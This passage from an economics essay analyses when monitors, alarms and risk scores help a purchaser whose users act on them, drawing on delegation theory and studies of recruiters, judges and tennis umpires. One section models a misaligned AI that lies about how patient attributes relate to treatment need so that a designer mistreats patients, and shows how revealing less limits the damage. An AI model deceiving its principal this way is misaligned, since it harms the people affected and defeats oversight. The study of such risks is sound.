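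A well-informed user could also benefit from the detail that an alarm discards. Suppose a reviewer has the same costs as the company and runs a separate check that flags 80 per cent of harmful runs and 20 per cent of sound ones. With the check alone, the company's expected loss is 8. Adding the full score lowers it to 4.7, but adding the alarm at 0.2 lowers it only to 5.95. Most of that difference arises because the alarm's threshold is too low for this reviewer, who stops every flagged run anyway. The alarm therefore matters only for unflagged runs, which are much safer on average. If it sounds above 0.5 instead, the expected loss is 4.8, almost as low as with the full score.

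McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, reach the same conclusion in a model where an algorithm recommends a safe or a risky action to a person with private information. The best recommendation is generally not the action the algorithm would choose if it decided alone. In their worked example, the person and the algorithm each see one number between 0 and 1, and the risky action turns out badly if the sum is at least 1. The algorithm should recommend caution when its own number is above one half, regardless of how bad each of the two mistakes is.

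McLaughlin and Spiess are mainly concerned, however, that people may treat a recommendation as a reference point. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may face more blame if the defendant commits a crime than a judge who had no advice. They model this as an extra loss when a person goes against the recommendation and is wrong. The person then follows recommendations too often and ignores some of their own information, and in some cases giving any recommendation is worse than giving none.

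This can happen in the reviewer's case. If the reviewer feared blame too much to stop any run the alarm had cleared, even flagged runs would be released whenever the alarm was silent. With the alarm set at 0.5, the company's expected loss would be 10, compared with 8 without an alarm. Moving the alarm back to 0.2 would clear fewer runs and reduce the loss to 6.4. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's advice to give a recommendation less often if people follow it too readily. Their proof holds under some regularity conditions when the extra loss is small. They also suggest withholding recommendations when the algorithm is unsure.

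Fear of blame can help a purchaser whose user would otherwise ignore the alarm. If the launch team expected an extra loss of about 53 from missing a harmful run after an alarm, it would follow the alarm at 0.2. People sometimes give recommendations too much weight, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's evidence too little. A purchaser would therefore need to test an alarm on its actual users before relying on either effect.

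### What to reveal to an AI that may be misaligned

In all these designs, the purchaser knows roughly what the user wants, but she may not if the user is an AI system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent only if their values are almost perfectly aligned. Giving the AI less information is one way to delegate less.

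Fudenberg and Liang study this option with a medical example. A designer decides which patients should receive a risky treatment. She gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly and loses 1 for each she treats wrongly. She knows what share of patients need the treatment but not how other attributes, such as diet or symptom pattern, relate to that need. She chooses which attributes to show an AI, and the AI reports how they relate to the need for treatment. She then treats every group in which the AI reports that at least half of the patients need the treatment.

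The AI knows the truth and either shares the designer's aims or wants the opposite. A misaligned AI can lie, but its figures have to agree with the overall share of patients who need treatment, which the designer already knows. Many lies pass this check. Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment and the designer reveals an attribute that 40 per cent of patients have. At best, the attribute marks exactly the patients in need, the AI reports this, and the designer's payoff is 0.4 per patient. At worst, the attribute marks the same patients, but the AI reports that none of them needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. These figures still add up to 40 per cent, so the designer treats the other 60 per cent of patients, none of whom needs it, and her payoff is −0.6 per patient.

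She can limit the damage by revealing a rarer attribute. If just under 20 per cent of patients have it, the AI cannot persuade her to treat the rest, because that would require more than 40 per cent of all patients to need treatment. The last column of the table weights the best and worst cases by the probability of each kind of AI.

| What the designer reveals | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the probability of misalignment is |
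|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that 40% of patients have | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| An attribute that just under 20% have | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the middle option is never strictly better than both others. The designer should allow the AI full influence when the probability of misalignment is below one half, and reveal nothing when it is above. A designer who wants a firm limit on harm can still reveal only rare attributes. For example, if 30 per cent of patients need treatment and she will accept mistreating at most 10 per cent, she should reveal only attributes that single out no more than 10 per cent.

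The answer changes again if the designer can choose how informative the attributes can be. When no more than a third of patients need treatment and she is fairly unsure whether the AI is misaligned, Fudenberg and Liang find that she should choose attributes that can identify patients who certainly need treatment but cannot rule out the need for treatment in anyone else. If 20 per cent need treatment, such attributes are best when the probability of misalignment is between 0.4 and 0.625. At a probability of one half, she would let the AI single out about 10.6 per cent of patients. Her expected payoff would be only about 0.011 per patient, compared with zero under either full disclosure or none.

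These thresholds depend on extreme assumptions. The best case requires both an aligned AI and a perfectly informative attribute. Treating the weight on that case as the probability of alignment therefore overstates what an aligned AI could do with a useless attribute. The model also covers only one round of decisions, so the designer cannot learn from the results, and it assumes that the AI's aims are either identical to the designer's or directly opposed to them. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work, although users who share some of the purchaser's aims, like the company's teams, are the ones for whom the alarm was useful.

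## Limiting the user's discretion and changing the user's pay

Hiding part of the score works only if the user cannot find it elsewhere. If the user has the full score, the company can still restrict what the user does with it or change what the user gains and loses from each decision. The operations team is a good test case because the company loses more when the team has the full score than when nobody does. A needless stop loses the team 30 (in thousands of dollars) and the company 10, while a missed harmful run loses each of them 160. The team therefore releases every run that scores below 0.43. The company's expected loss is then 8.49 per run, compared with 8 if nobody had the score and 6.4 if the team stopped every run that scored above 0.2.

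### Three ways to move the threshold

The simplest remedy is a binding rule to stop every run that scores above 0.2. If the team obeys, the score is worth the full 1.6 per run to the company, 2.09 more than when the team decides freely. The score would still have positive value if the team obeyed on more than about 23 per cent of runs, chosen at random, and used its own threshold on the rest.

The company could instead charge the team 320 for each harmful run it releases. A miss would then cost the team 480. Its stop ratio would be 4 × 30/480 = 0.25, the same as the company's, and its threshold would fall to 0.2. At that threshold the team releases a harmful run 0.8 per cent of the time, so it expects to pay 2.56 per run. The company can return this money as a fixed fee, which doesn't change the threshold because it doesn't depend on what the team decides.

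The third remedy is to pay the team 20 for each needless stop, which cuts its loss from 30 to 10 and also moves its threshold to 0.2. But the team would then make a needless stop on 51.2 per cent of runs, so the bonus would cost 10.24 per run. That exceeds the company's gain of 2.09, so the company would lose money unless it could reduce the team's fixed fee.

Penalties and bonuses work by changing the ratio between the team's two losses. A bonus of b for a needless stop and a penalty of p for a miss give the team the company's threshold whenever

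(30 − b) / (160 + p) = 10 / 160

A bonus of 4 and a penalty of 256 satisfy this equation. The expected bonus and the expected penalty are then both about 2.05, so the company could introduce this scheme without changing the fixed fee.

| Remedy | Expected payment to the team, per run | What the company has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to stop above 0.2 | 0 | The score and the team's action |
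| Penalty of 320 for a miss | −2.56 | Harm from released runs |
| Bonus of 20 for a needless stop | 10.24 | Whether stopped runs were sound |
| Bonus of 4 and penalty of 256 | 0 | Harm from released runs, and whether stopped runs were sound |
| Charge of 18.8 for every release | −5.57 | The team's action |

### What each remedy needs

To apply a penalty, the company has to find out later which released runs were harmful. If it can trace only half of them, it has to double the penalty to 640 to have the same effect. A bonus is harder to administer because stopping a run usually prevents anyone from learning what it would have done. The company would have to examine stopped runs afterwards, and the team would have a reason to argue that its stops were needless.

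The charge in the last row of the table avoids both problems. The team pays 18.8 for every release, which lowers its loss from a needless stop, relative to releasing the run, by 18.8 and raises its loss from a miss by the same amount. Its losses become 11.2 and 178.8, which match the company's ratio of 1 to 16. The company doesn't need to know how any run would have turned out.

A charge need not be monetary. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, study a principal who has limited scope for payments but can require wasteful paperwork for some of the agent's choices. A form that took $18,800 of staff time to complete for each release would move the team's threshold to 0.2. Unlike a monetary charge, the 5.57 per run spent on paperwork would go to nobody. If the company had to compensate the team for it, the company would pay more than the 2.09 it gained. Ambrus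 and Egorov find that paperwork is costly to the principal because the agent has to be willing to take the job, but that the best contract sometimes includes it anyway.

Penalties also work only if the user can pay them. If the team could pay only 160 for a miss, its threshold would be 0.27 and the score would be worth 1.39 to the company. Half the penalty achieves about 90 per cent of the gain because the disagreement loss grows with the square of the gap between the thresholds.

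The penalty also exposes the team to risk. Over 100 runs, the team can expect to pay $256,000 in penalties, but it has a 45 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 19 per cent chance of paying at least $640,000. A risk-averse team would want a fixed fee above 2.56 to accept this. It would also give the large penalty extra weight and stop more runs than the company wants, so the company would have to set the penalty lower. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, note that pay that motivates a risk-averse agent often makes the agent bear unwanted risk. They add that models of this trade-off do not easily explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage.

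A rule puts no penalty money at risk, but it can become outdated. If everyone learned that half of the runs in a new batch were harmful, a team facing the penalty would lower its threshold to 0.06, and the company's expected loss would be 4.71. A team following the old rule would keep releasing runs below 0.2, and the expected loss would be 6.4. Stopping every run would reduce that loss to 5, so under the outdated rule the score would again leave the company worse off.

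Whether the team accepts a remedy depends on what happens if it refuses. By its own reckoning, it loses 13.71 per run when it uses the score freely, 16.64 under the rule and 24 without the score. If the company can withhold the score, the team will accept the rule to get it. But if the team is a separate firm that already has the score, it would want 2.93 per run to accept the rule, which is more than the company would gain from the rule. The two would do better to agree on a threshold of one third, because the company would gain 1.38 and could easily compensate the team for its loss of 0.51.

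### When the user knows something the score leaves out

So far the team has known only each run's score. Now suppose it also recognises a quarter of the sound runs as sound, perhaps because it has run the same jobs many times, and never mistakes a harmful run for one of these. Under the rule, the team must still stop a familiar run that scores above 0.2, so the company's expected loss remains 6.40.

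If the team decides freely, it releases every run it recognises as sound. The remaining runs are more dangerous on average, so its threshold for them falls from 0.43 to 0.36. The company's expected loss is 6.60, slightly worse than under the rule. If the team recognises half of the sound runs, its threshold for the remaining runs falls to 0.27 and the company's expected loss is 4.50. The company does better with discretion than with the rule once the team can recognise more than about 28 per cent of the sound runs.

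| Company's expected loss when the team recognises | None of the sound runs | A quarter | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score, team decides | 8.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Score, binding rule at 0.2 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Score, team decides | 8.49 | 6.60 | 4.50 |
| Score, team decides and pays 320 for each miss | 6.40 | 5.05 | 3.56 |

The first row shows that comparing only the rule with free use of the score can miss a better option, which is to have no score. If the team recognises more than a fifth of the sound runs, the company does better with no score than with the score and the rule. If the team decides freely, the score makes the company worse off however many sound runs the team recognises, because the team still releases too many of the others.

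The penalty does better than the rule because it corrects the team's losses and leaves the team free to use what it knows. The alarm from the previous section needs no enforcement and does almost as well, with losses of 5.12 and 3.84.

A company that can use neither might allow a limited number of exceptions. If the team recognises a quarter of the sound runs, about 12.8 per cent of all runs are both familiar and above 0.2. A limit at that level would let the team release all of these runs and leave no exceptions for riskier ones, at an expected loss of 5.12. If the team actually recognised none, it would use its exceptions on runs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss would be 6.79, only 0.39 more than under the strict rule.

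### Delegation theory

Economists study the choice between rules and discretion in delegation theory. Its basic model comes from Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). A principal chooses which actions to permit, and an agent who is better informed but wants something different picks one of them.

For example, suppose a road authority lets a manager set a repair budget. The amount needed is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and only the manager learns it. He always wants to spend $100,000 more than that. If the authority's loss is the square of the gap between spending and need, its best policy is to let him spend any amount up to $900,000. This cap constrains him only when the need is above $800,000, and it reduces the authority's expected loss by 13 per cent compared with free choice. Fixing the budget at $500,000 would make the expected loss more than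 eight times as large as under free choice, because spending would not reflect what the manager knows. The best cap falls as his bias grows, and once he wants to overspend by $500,000 or more, he always spends the full amount allowed.

Holmström proved that a permitted range of this kind, with no gaps in it, is the best policy under these assumptions. Alonso and Matouschek show in *Optimal delegation* (2008) that, more generally, such a range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Melumad and Shibano found in 1991 that the principal may do better to offer only two options if the bias depends strongly on the state.

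These results apply when the principal cannot make payments that depend on what the agent does, so they exclude penalties, which would be the company's best remedy in the table. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) also drops the assumption that the principal can commit to a policy. In its model, a principal deals with a succession of agents, and if the agents' bias is small, the best arrangement is again to let them decide up to a limit.

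The company's problem differs from the budget example because each run allows only two actions. The company can require a stop above some score and let the team choose below it, but the best limit is either 0.2 or none at all, whatever share of sound runs the team recognises. Any limit between 0.2 and the team's threshold lets through more dangerous runs, and any limit above the team's threshold only stops runs that the team knows to be sound.

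### Recruiters who overrule a job test

The example assumes that the company knows how many sound runs its team recognises. In practice, a purchaser who sees a user overrule the monitor has to work out whether the user knew better or had different goals. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) develops a way to learn about this from ordinary personnel records.

One study covered 15 firms that bought an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). The firms' recruiters saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms wanted people who would stay, since they paid for weeks of training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. A manager at the test supplier said that recruiters always had targets for filling vacancies and often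 for short-term retention. Recruiters may also have favoured certain kinds of people or trusted their own interviews too much.

The data cover about 266,000 hires, 91,000 of them after testing began. Firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while allowing for differences between places and periods. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25 per cent longer. The test was therefore useful to the firms on average, even though they left the hiring decision to recruiters.

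Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired. On average, recruiters made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. In the study's model, recruiters make more exceptions if they have better private information or are more biased. Better information on its own would lead to better hires. So if recruiters who make more exceptions hire worse workers, bias or error must be at least part of the reason.

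The 445 recruiters in the data fit this description. Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher, about 10 percentage points, hired workers who stayed 6 per cent less time, after controlling for location and applicant quality. The test's benefit was also smaller at locations where recruiters made more exceptions. It was 0.23 log points at the average location and fell by 0.14 for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate. If the decline is linear, the test would be worth nothing to a firm at a location whose exception rate is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average.

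A second comparison uses applicants whom a recruiter passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Greens passed over in favour of a red applicant stayed 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows passed over in favour of a red stayed 12 per cent longer.

The main weakness is that the records don't include job offers. A recruiter who hires a yellow after every green has turned the job down appears to have overruled the test. The results held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where recruiters are less likely to run out of greens. They also checked whether recruiters were giving up retention to get faster workers. Among 62,427 workers with output data, they found no evidence that exceptions raised output per hour.

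The study can therefore reject the idea that recruiters overrule the test only because they know better. It cannot tell whether they have different aims from the firm or make mistakes, because the bias in the model covers both. No firm removed its recruiters' discretion, so the study does not measure what a binding rule would achieve. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting exceptions, giving recruiters more feedback or tying their pay to performance. They warn that tighter limits could demoralise recruiters and waste the knowledge of good ones, and that private judgement may matter more in skilled jobs.

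### Judges and risk scores in Virginia

A firm can pay a recruiter according to how long new workers stay, but a state can hardly fine a judge for a lenient sentence. In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines and left the final decision to judges. The state wanted to keep a large share of low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison and allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) examined what judges did with the score.

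Judges responded to recommendations for alternatives to incarceration. Nonviolent offenders whose scores barely qualified them for such a recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed one, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

To estimate the score's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for it with those who were not, before and after its introduction. The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the published article reports results for 64,594 defendants. The estimated effects were increases of 1 percentage point in incarceration and 0.8 points in new felony convictions within three years, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The state had paid for a tool that influenced individual sentences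 but produced neither the drop in incarceration nor the drop in crime it might have expected.

The judges' treatment of young defendants suggests why. Young people are more likely to reoffend, and the score reflects this, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. According to the appendix, young defendants received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than those of older defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, after allowing for differences between judges.

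This separates aims from private knowledge better than the hiring study does. The score already includes age, so a judge who is lenient to young defendants is probably not acting on evidence of low risk that the score misses. But some judges may wrongly believe that young people are less likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version, say only that the deviations are "suggestive of alternative objectives". The longer sentences given to Black defendants are harder to defend. With the same controls, they were about 12 per cent longer, and the gap remained when the researchers added a risk prediction that took race into account.

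Judges' use of the score raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Simulations suggest that a binding rule, with full compliance, would have raised it by 15. The effect on overall incarceration depends on the sentences the rule would impose, and ranges from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 5 in the appendix's four simulations. A rule would have replaced the judges' priorities with the state's, and people who share the judges' view of youth would not consider this an improvement.

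Even perfect compliance could not have made the score very accurate. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the score ranked the reoffender as the higher risk about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built for comparison did so 59 per cent of the time.

Stevenson and Doleac conclude that a risk score is unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations. In their interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than detaining someone who would not have, which suggests that judges already face a different kind of penalty. For sex offenders, Virginia's score could only be used to recommend longer sentences, yet average sentences fell, possibly because a low score gave judges political cover to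 be lenient.

### Recommendations and automatic release in Kentucky

Kentucky is one place to test whether a recommendation provides this kind of cover. In 2011, according to The Intercept (2020), it became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, as part of reforms to reduce incarceration and its cost. Judges still made the final decision and often departed from the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who use Kentucky as one of two case studies, stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them.

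Some Kentucky judges defend their discretion by arguing that the assessment omits relevant facts. In The Advocate-Messenger's *Judges*, one judge objects that it ignores the current charge, the defendant's drug or alcohol use, and whether the defendant is on probation or parole. Such facts could justify some departures, as the familiar runs do in the company's case, but we can't tell from the objection how many departures they explain.

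The economist Alex Albright used the 2011 change to separate two effects of the tool. According to the Minneapolis Fed's account of the study, Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976, so predictions were already available when the reform added a recommendation not to set money bail for lower-risk defendants. The recommendation should have changed nothing if judges used the algorithm only to predict misconduct, but it should have made them more lenient towards lower-risk defendants if it also reduced the blame they expected when a released defendant reoffended.

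Bail decisions did change, which supports the second explanation. A recommendation can therefore work like a change in pay, because it changes the consequences of a mistake for the user. This design separates the effect of incentives from that of new information about risk. It does not show whether judges who reject a recommendation have different aims or know something more about the defendant.

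Kentucky also tried a binding rule. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) studies a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. It cut total hours in detention by 43 per cent. Failures to appear in court rose by 3.3 percentage points, and arrests for new offences before trial rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Whether the rule improved outcomes depends on how many fewer hours of detention would justify one more missed court date. The study measures the combined effect of removing discretion, so it cannot separate the role of the judges' aims from that of their knowledge either.

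Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, address the question of knowledge more directly by measuring the accuracy of judges' overrides in bail cases. They find that 90 per cent of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and that most of these judges' overrides are no better than random. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so the researchers could measure accuracy against an aim the judges were supposed to share. This measure still cannot distinguish a judge who overrode the algorithm out of sympathy from one who misjudged the risk.

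Overrides make decisions worse for 90 per cent of judges, but a single rule for everyone would discard whatever the remaining tenth know. Full discretion would keep that knowledge but also let the harmful overrides continue. A purchaser with enough records of past overrides could instead set limits for each user.

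## When the watched party changes its behaviour

The calculations so far have mostly held the hidden state fixed, so they include only the monitor's value in guiding the user's actions. A monitor can also create value by changing what the watched party does. The purchaser still depends on the user in that case, because the watched party responds to what it expects the user to do with the signal.

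### The informativeness principle

The basic theory comes from Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). A principal can see her agent's output but not his effort, and output also depends on luck. Tying pay to output motivates the agent but exposes him to risk, so if he is risk-averse, she has to pay him more on average. Holmström asks when a second signal, alongside output, would allow a better contract.

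In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he explains the answer with an agent who chooses between high and low effort. If the principal is risk neutral and wants high effort, the best contract satisfies

1 / u′(s) = λ + μ(1 − f_L / f_H)

Here s is the pay for a particular result, and u′(s) is the utility the agent gets from one more dollar at that level of pay. The terms f_L and f_H are the probabilities of the result under low and high effort. The positive constants λ and μ take whatever values make the agent accept the job and choose high effort. The formula gives higher pay for results relatively more likely under high effort. A second signal should therefore affect pay only if, for a given output, it changes the ratio f_L / f_H.

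Under the *informativeness principle*, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort beyond what output already shows. The information can be indirect. In one of Holmström's examples, a machine can break down because of a part the repairman maintains or one he cannot control. Knowing which part failed lets the principal pay him more when the failure was outside his control. In another, a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take. The size of the loss then gives no further information about the precautions, so the householder should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest.

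Suppose a contractor could earn $100,000 elsewhere. Its utility is the square root of its pay in thousands of dollars, and careful work reduces its utility by 2 units. The contractor would get 10 units of utility elsewhere, so its pay for careful work must give it 12. A company that could see the contractor's effort would therefore pay $144,000. Careful work succeeds 80 per cent of the time and careless work 50 per cent. If pay can depend only on whether the work succeeds, the cheapest contract that makes careful work worthwhile pays about $177,800 for a success and $44,400 for a failure. The average payment is about $151,100, and the extra $7,100 compensates the contractor for risk.

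If the company adds an independent check that careful work passes 80 per cent of the time and careless work 50 per cent, it can spread the incentive over two results. Average pay then falls to 146.8, so the check is worth 4.3. If careful work passed only 55 per cent of the time, the check would still be worth about 0.2. Holmström proves that any informative signal, however noisy, has positive value if it costs nothing to obtain and use.

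This value comes from the company's advance promise to make pay depend on the check, not from any later choice of action. Under each contract the contractor works carefully, and the company knows it, so when the work fails the check, the company learns only that the contractor was unlucky. As Holmström notes in the lecture, the best contract rewards and punishes as if the principal were inferring the agent's effort, even though the principal already knows it.

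The principle does not show how much a signal is worth, and it depends on several assumptions. The agent must be risk averse, because a risk-neutral agent could bear all the risk. If the principal can offer only simple contracts, an informative signal may not help. Holmström's proof also relies on the *first-order approach*, which checks only that the agent would not gain from a small change in effort. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau and Gottlieb, 2018) examines the principle without that shortcut. Most important for delegated monitoring, both parties must see the signal and the principal must keep her promise.

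### A monitor that works only in someone else's hands

To see what happens without a binding promise, suppose the company hires a contractor to run its AI agent. The contractor can secretly skip the safety tests, which saves it $5,000 and costs the company $20,000. A monitor of the contractor's records raises an alarm in 80 per cent of the cases where the contractor skips the tests and in 5 per cent of those where it runs them. The alarm comes too late to prevent the harm, but the company can suspend the contractor, which costs the contractor $10,000 and the company $3,000.

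If the company reads the alarms itself, it ignores them all, because a suspension costs it 3 and recovers nothing. The contractor expects this and skips the tests, so the monitor is worth nothing. Now suppose the company instead gives the alarms to a compliance office that suspends the contractor after every alarm.

| | Company reads the alarms | Compliance office acts on every alarm |
|---|---|---|
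| Contractor's payoff if it skips the tests | 5 | 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −3 |
| Contractor's payoff if it runs the tests | 0 | −0.05 × 10 = −0.5 |
| Contractor's choice | Skip | Run |
| Company's expected loss | 20 | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 |
| Value of the monitor to the company | 0 | 19.85 |

The monitor gets its value from the office's willingness to suspend the contractor, even though the company disagrees with every suspension after the event. The earlier result was that, with a fixed state, a user who shares the purchaser's default can never make the monitor worth more than the purchaser could by using it herself. The office does share the company's default, since neither would suspend the contractor without an alarm. But the result does not hold here, because it took the probability of harm as given.

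The office does not have to act every time. If it acts on a share p of the alarms, the contractor runs the tests when

p × (0.80 − 0.05) × 10 > 5

so p has to be above two thirds. False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish the contractor even when it behaves well. If the monitor raised false alarms more than 30 per cent of the time, a suspension costing 10 could not deter the contractor at all. An office that acted on every alarm would then add the cost of suspensions to the cost of skipped tests. The company's expected loss would be 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4, and the monitor would be worth −2.4.

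### When every alarm is false

Once deterrence works, the contractor always runs the tests, so every alarm is false. Both the office and the company know this. Each suspension punishes an innocent contractor and costs the company money, but if the office stopped suspending contractors, the contractor would start skipping tests again.

An office that cared only about justice would therefore not act on every alarm. Suppose it can suspend only after an alarm, and that it gains 3 from suspending a guilty contractor and loses 3 from suspending an innocent one. It would ignore every alarm if the contractor never skipped the tests, and act on every alarm if the contractor always skipped them. In the only stable outcome, which lies between these cases, the contractor skips the tests about 6 per cent of the time, half of the alarms are true, and the office acts on two thirds of all alarms. The company's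 expected loss is about 1.4 and the monitor is worth 18.6. The office's concern for justice raises the company's expected loss by about 1.2, but the monitor is still worth far more than it would be if the company used it itself.

To get the full 19.85, the company needs a user who will act even when an alarm is almost certainly false. A contract could make suspension automatic, or the office's managers might have to explain every alarm they ignore while another department pays for the suspensions. Either way, the contractor loses 0.5 on average from false alarms. If the contractor can refuse the job, the company may have to pay it 0.5 more, which would reduce the monitor's value to 19.35.

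A company that expects to deal with the contractor again may be able to act on the alarms itself. Suppose the contractor sees how the company responds and, after one ignored alarm, skips every later test. Acting on an alarm costs 3 now, while ignoring it costs 19.85 in each later round. Acting is worthwhile if each round has at least a 13 per cent chance of being followed by another. Holmström similarly explains that firms honour unwritten promises to their employees because they care about their reputation in the labour market.

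Delegation can also replace a promise that outsiders could not verify. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee studies a government that can commit to the broad totals of its tax audit policy but not to the details, because the public cannot check how it allocates the audit budget. The government can do as well as if it could commit to every detail by handing the audits to a manager and basing the manager's pay on those totals, but not by keeping control and committing only to the same totals.

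### Why delegated monitoring can pay

Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, asks whether a principal should monitor an agent herself or hire a supervisor to do it. Both would use the same monitoring technology, so the supervisor has no advantage in skill. Whoever monitors learns the result privately, and nobody can commit to monitoring in advance. Strausz finds that delegation is profitable for two reasons.

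One benefit of hiring a supervisor is what Strausz calls the incentive effect. A principal who monitors the agent herself has to get her incentive to do so from the agent's pay, for example from the wages she saves when she catches him slacking. A single pay schedule then has to motivate both his work and her monitoring. If she hires a supervisor, she can set the supervisor's pay separately from the agent's.

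The other is the commitment effect, which lets the principal promise kinds of pay that would not be believable if she monitored in person. Suppose she promises the agent a bonus if she finds evidence of hard work. If she finds it, she can avoid paying the bonus by keeping quiet, so the agent has little reason to trust her. A supervisor who doesn't pay the bonus has no such reason to hide the evidence. *External vs Internal Monitors* (Will 1998) describes delegation in Strausz's model as a commitment to reveal evidence.

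However, the supervisor and the agent may agree on a false report and share the gains. The larger the payment that depends on a report, the more they can gain by falsifying it, so collusion limits the rewards the principal can offer. Strausz shows that this weakens the commitment effect, but that the incentive effect still makes delegation profitable.

In the deterrence example, the contractor would pay up to 10 to have the office ignore an alarm. A bribe above about 6.7 would deter the contractor from skipping the tests, as a suspension would. But an office that wanted bribes would prefer to ask for slightly less than 6.7, because the contractor would then keep skipping the tests and the office would collect about 5.3 per round on average. If it asked for 10, it would deter the contractor and collect only 0.5 per round, all from false alarms. With the smaller bribe, the monitor would again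 be worth nothing to the company, so the office's honesty matters as much as its firmness.

### Why a purchaser may prefer to know less

In Strausz's model the principal gains by delegating the monitoring. She may also gain by having less information. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) shows that cheaper information about an agent's performance can weaken his incentives, because it makes the principal's threats harder to believe.

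Suppose a company threatens to replace a contractor after any failure. The contractor loses 10 if it is replaced. Careless work saves it 5 but raises the chance of failure by 70 percentage points. The expected penalty for carelessness is therefore 7, more than the 5 saved, so the contractor takes care. The threat is believable because neither side knows at first whether the contractor is skilled, and a failure makes the company doubt the contractor's skill enough to prefer someone new.

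Now the company gets a cheap test of skill. Half the contractors are skilled, and the company would rather keep a skilled contractor even after a failure, so the expected penalty for carelessness falls from 7 to 3.5. This is less than the 5 the contractor saves by being careless. The test improves each decision about whom to keep, but it removes the reason to work carefully. The company might do better without the test, unless it could commit to replacing skilled contractors after a failure too.

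*Timing of Verification Procedures* (Strausz, 2005) compares monitoring with auditing, which gives the principal additional information. This information increases the tension between motivating the agent to work and motivating the principal to check, so auditing requires steeper incentives. *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard* (Crémer, 2010) finds that reducing the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal private information.

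### Tennis umpires under electronic review

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) uses professional tennis to study how people respond when a monitor can overturn their decisions. The monitor is Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. From 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge an official's call, and a screen then showed Hawk-Eye's result to the whole stadium. The officials still had to make their first call without seeing that result.

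Hawk-Eye recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could identify officials' mistakes both with and without review. They compared 109 men's singles matches played without review to 589 played with it. They also used challenge records to work out the officials' original calls.

For balls landing within 100 millimetres of a line, umpires' first calls were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often under review, after adjusting for differences between shots and matches. That is a fall of about 8 per cent from the original error rate, but it is not statistically significant. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, presents an 8 per cent fall as an improvement in accuracy. The revised study finds only no evidence that accuracy declined. That still counts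 against the worry that officials would take less care once a machine could correct them.

The kinds of mistake officials made changed more clearly. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share they wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

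Officials may have leaned towards mistaken "in" calls because the rules make them less awkward to correct. Reversing one during a rally usually settles the point at once. An "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Within matches, officials also shifted away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and they shifted more after a mistaken "out" call.

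The study's main weakness is that tournaments did not adopt review at random. When the researchers looked only at tournaments they observed under both systems, the contrast between the two sides of the line fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The study also cannot show whether the officials were avoiding embarrassment, avoiding disputes or learning from their mistakes.

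The officials' response also changes what the system is worth. The table gives the raw number of mistakes per 100 calls within 100 millimetres of a line. The second row shows what that number would have been if officials had made the same calls as before and review had corrected the same fraction of each kind of mistake as it actually did.

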